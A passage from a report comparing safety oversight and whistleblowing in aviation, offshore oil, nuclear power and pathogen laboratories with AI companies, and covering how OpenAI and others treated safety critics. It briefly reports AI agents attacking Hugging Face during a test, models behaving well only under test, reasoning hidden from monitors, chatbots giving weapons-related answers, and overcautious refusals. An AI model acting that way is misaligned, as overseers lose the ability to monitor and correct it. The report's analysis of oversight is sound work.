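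Aviation has handled dissent among designers less well. The FAA has long relied on authorised representatives like Boeing's because it lacks the staff to approve every design itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that bringing the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A 2005 rule let manufacturers choose and manage the representatives, which exposed them to the kind of pressure that Boeing's representatives reported before the 737 MAX crashes. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who the representatives are and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

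### Safety cases in the North Sea

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Workers on one shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Two connected platforms kept producing while Piper Alpha burned, partly because their managers were reluctant to stop without approval from shore. These managers lacked effective stop authority, the recognised power to halt an activity for safety reasons.

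Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator produce a safety case, a document in which it identifies how a major accident could happen, estimates the risks and shows that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator has to accept the case before the installation can operate. The firm therefore has to show that its installation is safe, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. Cullen also wanted safety regulation taken away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, and the government gave it to the Health and Safety Executive.

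Safety cases can miss dangers if their writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked and ignited, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The gas company chief executive described in the first section made the same mistake about his valves.

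Formal authority to stop work has a similar weakness. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in 2010, but nobody halted work when a pressure test gave worrying results. The well blew out that night, killing 11.

### Running an AI company like a nuclear plant

These arrangements work best in combination. Galatis reported the problem outside the company, the NRC could keep the plant shut, and INPO's members would suffer from an accident at another company's plant. Davis-Besse shows what can happen when the regulator has the power to act but lacks the information.

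David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 of its most advanced models (C5N, *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*), wanted AI companies to learn from such industries. He resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error", which he thinks is no longer acceptable as AI becomes more capable. He called for layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also argued that losing control of an AI system could do much more harm than a single meltdown (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

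Robinson's argument was mainly about culture, though Engadget's headline presents it as a call for regulation. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as saying that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". The Millstone case partly supports him, because the plant's managers broke existing rules. But the company's own reviewers had been recommending a better culture since 1991, and little changed until the NRC refused to let the plant run. Robinson admits he is still working out how to put his proposal into practice.

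Engineers understand fairly well how a reactor core melts, so a reactor's safety case can list the ways it might happen. They can't yet reliably list the ways an AI system might fail, which makes it hard to know what to check. Robinson himself warns that a model may recognise a safety test and behave well only while the test lasts. A risk estimate based on such tests could be as misleading as the one for Davis-Besse, and harder to correct.

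Harm may also begin before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator who inspected only finished products would have been too late to prevent it. Inspectors would need access during training and testing, much as the NRC's resident inspectors work at a nuclear plant while it is running.

Peer review would also be awkward for AI companies. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so they could let one another's engineers in without losing customers. AI companies compete directly and would worry about their secrets. Like the utilities, they could all face harsh restrictions after a disaster at one of them. But they don't share the cost of one another's accidents, so they have less reason to pay for a thorough inspection of a rival.

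ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports another objection, from officials who warn that authoritarian states could gain a decisive advantage if Western companies slow down alone. This is a serious argument against one country acting by itself, but not against every precaution. Protecting employees who report problems, for example, would probably slow a company very little and might even save it time. According to ynet, the chipmaker Nvidia argues that the answer is better engineering, such as hardware that confines AI agents. Nvidia sells such a product but could still be right. Good containment would be one of Robinson's layers, though someone would still have to listen to engineers who reported that it leaked.

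American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s and went on burning coal, whose pollution kills people every year. Critics of nuclear regulation might blame strict rules, and if they are right, copying those rules for AI could lead to deaths that AI might have prevented. How much regulation contributed is disputed, because orders had already collapsed before Three Mile Island as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose.

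The timing of the reforms is a bigger problem for Robinson's comparison. The utilities founded INPO after a meltdown, NASA set up its reporting system after a crash, and safety cases became compulsory offshore after Piper Alpha. These industries learned to be careful partly by trial and error, which Robinson says AI companies can no longer risk. AI companies could copy the reforms without repeating the accidents, but they would have to do so before a disaster forced anyone to agree.

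OpenAI says it is already being careful by tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. It also says it is willing to pause training or delay releases, and it recently shelved a model that failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving a product costs money, so this is evidence in its favour. Northeast Utilities also shut two of Millstone's reactors itself, but it needed the commissioners' permission to restart them, whereas OpenAI needs no American regulator's approval to resume training or releases after a pause.

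## Biological weapons and dangerous pathogens: oversight and its failures

A nuclear regulator can keep a plant shut until its owner changes how it operates. Nobody has that power over biological weapons, although a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than a reactor accident. Governments rely mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force in 1975 and that almost every country has joined.

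### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. They may still make vaccines and research defenses against an attack, so whether a laboratory breaks the ban often depends on what its staff intend. A factory that grows bacteria for a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one that grows them for a weapon.

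The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since the 1980s, members have been supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't send them.

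Diplomats spent years drafting an agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence programme. The first objection has some merit. Legitimate laboratories and weapons laboratories look so alike that an inspection that found nothing would be weak evidence of compliance, and other governments might rely on it too heavily. Without inspections, though, governments depend on their intelligence agencies and on people who leave weapons programmes for evidence of violations.

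### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that drafted and kept the founding documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat. This was supposedly a civilian organisation that made medicines, but it secretly developed biological weapons alongside army laboratories.

In April 1979, at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax after spores escaped from an army laboratory. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter without recording it in the log, and the next shift had started the machinery without the filter. He wasn't there and was repeating what he had heard. If he was right, the accident resembled the one on Piper Alpha, where the night shift didn't know a valve was missing.

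Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and Soviet doctors later presented the meat story to scientists in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible. The official denial lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in the region at the time of the outbreak.

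Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that year and changed his mind. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had disobeyed orders and hidden tissue samples from the autopsies. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the Soviet programme was far larger than Western intelligence agencies had thought. American and British inspectors visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, and Alibek, by his own later account, helped deceive them. He defected to the United States in 1992 and said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

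Defectors have reasons to make their stories dramatic, and other specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims. But he and Pasechnik agreed on the main point, and Yeltsin's government admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

A Biopreparat scientist who thought the work was wrong or dangerous had no regulator, court or newspaper to go to. Even Pasechnik, a director, had to leave the country to be heard. Tens of thousands of people kept the secret, so the silence of a large workforce is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

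Alibek also wrote that his superiors had told him the Americans were running a secret weapons programme. He believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found that they had shut theirs down, as President Nixon had ordered in 1969. A false belief about a rival can last twenty years inside a closed institution because nobody is in a position to correct it.

### Laboratories that check themselves

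Most research on dangerous pathogens is legal and aims to prevent disease. In the United States, the strictest rules cover select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government has listed because they could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Congress tightened these rules after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. A laboratory must register before it holds a listed agent and must report any theft, loss or release. The FBI vets everyone who will have access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory.

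The institutions that employ the scientists do much of the other checking. Since the 1970s, institutions that do genetic engineering with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, have had to appoint a biosafety committee. At least two members must have no other connection with the institution, but the institution chooses them too. The committees' duties now include reporting significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately (NIH, 2026).

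In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory. The bacterium was a select agent, so the university should have immediately told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency that oversees work with select agents. It waited more than a year, by which time Edward Hammond, who ran a tiny campaign group called the Sunshine Project, had begun requesting the university's records under Texas's public records law.

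Hammond's group later obtained documents showing that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to Q fever, another listed disease, and that the university hadn't reported this either. In the summer of 2007 the CDC suspended all of the university's select-agent research. Its inspectors found further violations, including unauthorised access to listed agents. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

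Texas A&M had a biosafety committee and was subject to federal rules and inspections, but the infections came to light only because an outsider, Hammond, used his legal right to request documents. He had that right because Texas A&M is a public university, and he would not have had it with a drug company. His group closed in 2008 for lack of money.

The number of incidents that laboratories reported each year then rose steeply. CDC staff counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010, including 11 laboratory infections. American scientists probably hadn't become that much more accident-prone, so the rise may mean that people had started to report incidents, as on Edmondson's hospital wards.

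#### McClain v. Pfizer

Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer's research site in Groton, Connecticut, complained about safety in her laboratory. She also came to believe that exposure to a genetically engineered virus there had made her ill. Pfizer dismissed her in 2005, saying she had stopped coming to work. She sued, and in 2010 a federal jury found that the company had retaliated against her for raising safety concerns and awarded her $1.37 million. The judge increased the total, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2012.

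The jury didn't decide whether the virus had made her ill, which Pfizer denied. The case therefore establishes retaliation, but people who cite it as proof that her laboratory was dangerous go too far. The appeal ended seven years after her dismissal, so a colleague with a similar worry might have remembered the dismissal more than the verdict.

#### Proposed changes to the committees

In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing its rules on biosafety committees, and it took comments until 19 October. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover all research on material hazardous to human health, whether or not it involves genetic engineering. They would also apply to work the NIH doesn't fund if the institution receives any NIH money. An official of each institution would have to sign an assurance of compliance, which the NIH would approve for four years at a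 time, and the institution would have to list the committee's current members on its website. These changes would make it easier to see who sits on a committee, but institutions would still review their own research.

### Who decides which experiments are too dangerous

In 2011, two research teams reported they had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. Defenders of this kind of research say it helps show which natural viruses might start a pandemic. Critics fear an altered virus could escape and start one.

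After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review such proposals. The committee's members were kept secret. It saw only the proposals that funding agencies referred to it, and it reviewed just a handful in its first few years.

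A broader policy, issued in May 2024, would have had researchers and their institutions make the first assessment of risk. It never properly took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order applied to work that makes pathogens more dangerous. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

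#### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments in seven categories if they could seriously harm society. They include making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening the protection that a vaccine gives, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. A proposal that might fall into one of the categories goes through several stages:

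1. The lead scientist decides whether the work meets the definition, or might, and attests to this in writing.
2. If it might, a review body of at least five people at the scientist's institution, none with a conflict of interest, helps to assess the risks and benefits.
3. An official of the institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.
4. A single federal board, separate from the scientist's institution, reviews the proposal and advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.

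The board sees the full assessment only if somebody has said the work might be dangerous. Funding agencies are supposed to check every answer, and the policy also lets the board audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year but sets no minimum. If the board audited 25% and recognised every wrong answer it audited, a laboratory that wrongly answered no every year would have a 68% chance of being caught within four years. At 2%, the chance would be about 8%.

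A scientist or institution that gives a false answer can lose current federal funding and up to five years of future funding. But a scientist who sincerely thinks an experiment is safe will answer no and expect no trouble, just as Stockton Rush expected none from the Titan.

The policy sets up no channel for a technician who disagrees with the lead scientist's answer, but it may help that technician indirectly. It makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is language from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its loss, and a whistleblower who sues on its behalf usually receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. If a knowingly false attestation won a $2 million grant and a court treated the whole grant as the loss, the technician's share would be $900,000 to $1.8 million.

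Private citizens can't use the False Claims Act to sue a state, and courts have generally treated state universities as part of the state. The Act would therefore have been of little use to an employee of Texas A&M, where the public records law worked. At a private institution, an employee could use the Act, but the public records law would be of little use.

The policy also doesn't bind institutions that receive no federal money, which are only "strongly encouraged" to copy its procedures. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop such research nationwide. The law firm Jones Day (2026) was still describing that gap in November. Purely computational work is exempt, even when it is used to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The exemption covers using AI to design a pathogen that nobody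 has yet made, though a White House group is supposed to monitor the field.

#### Objections from both sides

In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), who has campaigned against these experiments for years, calls the 2024 policy weak and the new one excellent. He also complains that researchers have resisted every attempt at control. He was responding to a newspaper article by the virologist Ian Lipkin and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which argued that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight pandemics. Wain-Hobson asked for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research helping to produce a test, drug or vaccine. His question is reasonable, and the answer should count for more than anyone's motives.

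Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

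Institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies, so nobody can yet say who is right. Lipsitch's objection is more serious for anyone who wants the rules to work. If scientists can't tell which experiments the rules cover, cautious ones will drop harmless work and confident ones will say their work isn't covered.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Comparing an AI company to Biopreparat because both have secrets would be unfair. Biological weapons are illegal, and governments that make them hide the whole enterprise, whereas AI companies sell their products openly and publish some of their safety tests. An unhappy employee of an AI company can resign and speak to a newspaper, at some personal sacrifice, but Pasechnik had to defect. Millions of people also use the products, so critics can find faults without help from insiders.

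Pathogen laboratories are a closer match. University laboratories and AI companies both do work that is legal and often valuable, and the people who can best see the danger depend on the organisation for their pay. Both also make the first judgement of how dangerous their own work is. Under the 2026 policy, at least one outside body can then recommend against funding a laboratory's work, which may be enough to stop it at a university that depends on federal grants. AI companies set their own danger thresholds and run many of the tests, and no American regulator has to approve a model before release.

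The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for biological risk, use software to block suspicious requests, and vet people who want access to more advanced capabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked these uses although no law required it to.

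Anthropic's disclosure compares well with Texas A&M's silence. The disclosure doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than chatbots whose makers have disclosed nothing, because open reporting can make an organization look worse, as it did for the hospital wards where staff weren't afraid to report errors. But Anthropic chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it missed.

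### The testers' dispute

AI companies hire biologists to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, did this work in 2025 and was so disturbed by one chatbot's answers that he went for a walk to clear his head. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company.

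Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the newspaper transcripts of his conversations with several chatbots. He said that companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it. He wants them to restrict more biological information to approved users. Another scientist, who had obtained a worrying answer from a Google product, asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisals.

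The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act on it. She added that Claude refuses some harmless biology questions because the company prefers to err on the side of caution. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Google said its own biologists had judged the conversations harmless and based on public information, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests.

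These replies address the substance of the warnings, so by this report's definition they are not simple dismissals. The companies' leaders do not scoff at the danger either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that nearly all the AI leaders it asks in private name a killer pathogen as their greatest worry, and five of them signed an open letter on the subject in June 2026. But a leader can fear biological weapons in general and still underrate a particular tester's warning, and each company's own employees judged that its safeguards were adequate.

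#### Whether the warnings were right

Critics of the testers argue that chatbots repeat what is already on the internet and that making a virus takes years of practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the early experiments. In one, 45 people planned an imaginary attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 people. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with the chatbot, and the reviewers concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. But studies this small can miss a modest effect, several of the reviewers worked for AI companies, and the models were much weaker than today's.

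Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, who thinks the argument that the information is already on the internet misses the large difference between having an answer assembled for you and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success. In a 2025 laboratory study, novices gained little from chatbots, partly because the chatbots often gave them bad advice, according to an analysis listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That result is only somewhat reassuring, because better models will presumably give better advice.

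The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought that some could help skilled biologists plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus from instructions, but he also worried about experienced people. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a conversation that is useless to a novice could still help a professional, and the companies' general assurances don't make clear whether they were about novices or professionals.

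Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the evidence is dangerous to publish. An engineer who doubts a submersible's safety can publish her measurements, but Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name, and Esvelt withheld some conversations altogether. Readers have to trust either the testers or the companies, both of whom have seen material they can't responsibly release.

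Somebody with a security clearance and no stake in the product could read the full transcripts and say who is right. The US government is the obvious place to find such a person, but several of its leading biosecurity experts left in 2025 and nobody has replaced them, according to the investigation. The White House replied that staff at several agencies still work on biodefence. Testers' contracts could also help by requiring them to report to a regulator. At Millstone, the outside overseer had to send its findings to the regulator and the company at the same time, whereas Relman's agreement keeps the public from learning even which company he tested.

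## How AI companies have treated safety critics

David Relman's confidentiality agreement covers one consulting job. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to sign a much broader agreement, in which they promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

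### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

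Journalists published the terms that May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. The journalists then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, though he may have signed them without reading closely. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would neither enforce the promise nor cancel their equity, which appeared to cover Kokotajlo's stake too.

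OpenAI generally asked departing employees to sign the agreements, including people who had no warning to give, so it was not responding to any particular concern. The agreements still worked like retaliation, with the penalty set before anyone spoke out. Altman's point that OpenAI never used the clause is only partly reassuring, because a company never has to carry out a threat that keeps everyone quiet. Some former employees probably kept quiet because of the threat, so the public record of complaints from before May 2024 is likely to be incomplete.

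That summer, a group of senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Altman said soon afterwards that the company had cancelled the old terms and wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI deserves some credit for reversing itself, though it did so only after the terms became public.

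#### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As mentioned earlier, they doubted that companies' bespoke governance would restrain them. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

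Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signatories accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements, which still covered internal information after OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism. The letter mainly asked for somewhere to take claims about dangerous products, and people can judge that request without knowing the confidential details. The objection would be serious if the letter had instead asked readers to believe that a certain product was dangerous.

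Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

By the time of the letter, many of the people best placed to object had left. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left in the preceding months. OpenAI had promised Jan Leike's team 20% of its computing power but did not provide it. The company closed the team the week he left, saying that it was spreading the work across its research groups. *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces a post in which Altman agreed with Leike, writing "he's right we have a lot more to do".

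### Doubting the critics' motives

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to an industry's own advantage, and Sacks was claiming that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of AI to get laws that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the California safety law his company had supported exempted smaller developers. That is a decent reply to the charge about motive, but neither the charge nor the reply is evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

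That same month, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this made it reasonable to ask who was funding Encode and whether the company's opponents were coordinating. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Several other nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring also received subpoenas.

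Kwon had a point, since parties to a lawsuit often ask who is backing the other side. It is less clear why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Of the four responses, this comes closest to discrediting, because OpenAI responded to a complaint about its conduct by asking who funded the complaint. Whether it was also retaliation depends on OpenAI's intent, which the subpoena does not show. Either way, answering a broad legal demand is much harder for a handful of campaigners than issuing one is for OpenAI.

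Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Early in 2026 the company disbanded his team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". These facts do not establish that OpenAI punished him, since he kept a senior job and the reorganisation could have happened without his criticism.

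### Firings with two explanations

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later gave his version on a podcast, which the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises, with a warning that it is only one side. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation after it removed Altman in 2023. He had also written a memo about what he considered weak security and shared it with board members. OpenAI told him he was fired for sending a document about safety planning to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues did this all the time. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

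In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who worked on the rules for its products and had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company also said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. No public evidence settles whether the accusation is true. If it is false, that would suggest OpenAI was retaliating against her and trying to discredit her. If it is true, her opposition to the erotica plan does not excuse the discrimination.

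#### October 2026

The firings that drew the most attention, around 1 October 2026, were those of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI. All three had argued publicly that the industry was moving too fast or losing control of its systems.

Their main technical worry concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Reading it is one of the few ways to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face attack comes from it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra passes some information through its internal layers a second time before it produces the next piece of text, so less of its reasoning is visible. OpenAI's documentation reports a substantial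 decrease in how well people can monitor that reasoning.

OpenAI did not dismiss this worry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. He added that he too feared a race towards models nobody could monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI released Astra two days after he said this. OpenAI could argue that Astra was only a modest step in a worrying direction, but the researchers' answer was that companies should take no further steps that way while they depend on monitoring for safety.

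On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that hid more of its thinking, and OpenAI began investigating who had leaked this. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set messages to disappear in encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom OpenAI suspected of the leak. A week later the company summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

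All three say that OpenAI gave them nothing in writing. They describe what it told them like this:

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR, or someone working for it, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
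| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened one message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, and the three deny being its source. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry, had a reason to talk to him.

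OpenAI's account has become a little more specific over time. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It then told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. They also praised the three for speaking up and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

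Some of this is plausible. A company that suspects someone of leaking its designs will naturally be alarmed by disappearing messages. Korbak replied that they are good security practice, but that does not make them an approved way to discuss company business. The three explanations also do not contradict each other, since each person could have broken a different rule.

Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says the only reason she got was the email, but the spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Perhaps the company objected to what it thinks she did with the access, but it has not said so. OpenAI also promises to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and she says hers was one.

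A third possibility is that the company made an honest mistake. Balesni told his followers that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An investigator looking for a leak will start with people who talk to outsiders, and at an AI company those people are disproportionately safety staff. Aschenbrenner's case also fits this explanation. A rule about sharing information can therefore affect safety researchers most, even if nobody at the company wants to silence them.

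Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, find it damning that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people who had reportedly done so. Such a promise obliges the company to tell employees what they may share, though it does not entitle each employee to decide that alone. The fired researchers say that OpenAI was still writing those rules during the Hugging Face inquiry. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for clear rules in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

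### The companies' better record

The same letter contains some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. In it, the dismissed researchers say that until the week they were fired they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. While still employed, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it. Balesni had said publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, a statement few employers in any industry would have tolerated for long. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes both posts.

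AI leaders have also issued such warnings. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They have not dismissed the danger in general. But signing a statement is easy, and it does not oblige anyone to accept an employee's claim that a particular system is unsafe.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that critics and leaders can sound alike. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked him, and in September 2026 he left, warning publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Soon afterwards Amodei endorsed "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work can catch up. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and later signed a deal with METR.

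Anthropic therefore adopted much of what its critics were asking for. Coxon may not have been the cause, because the Hugging Face attack had already frightened many people. A person can also accept a warning but reject the remedy. Someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone and keeps building it owes an explanation. Amodei argues that companies should slow down together, because one that stopped alone would leave the work to others. Critics may find this argument convenient, but they can examine it.

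The idea of pacing came from employees. In July 2026 more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to slow development. Wang, who coined the term, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff at such companies. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees. In September Altman also endorsed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic on outside evaluators.

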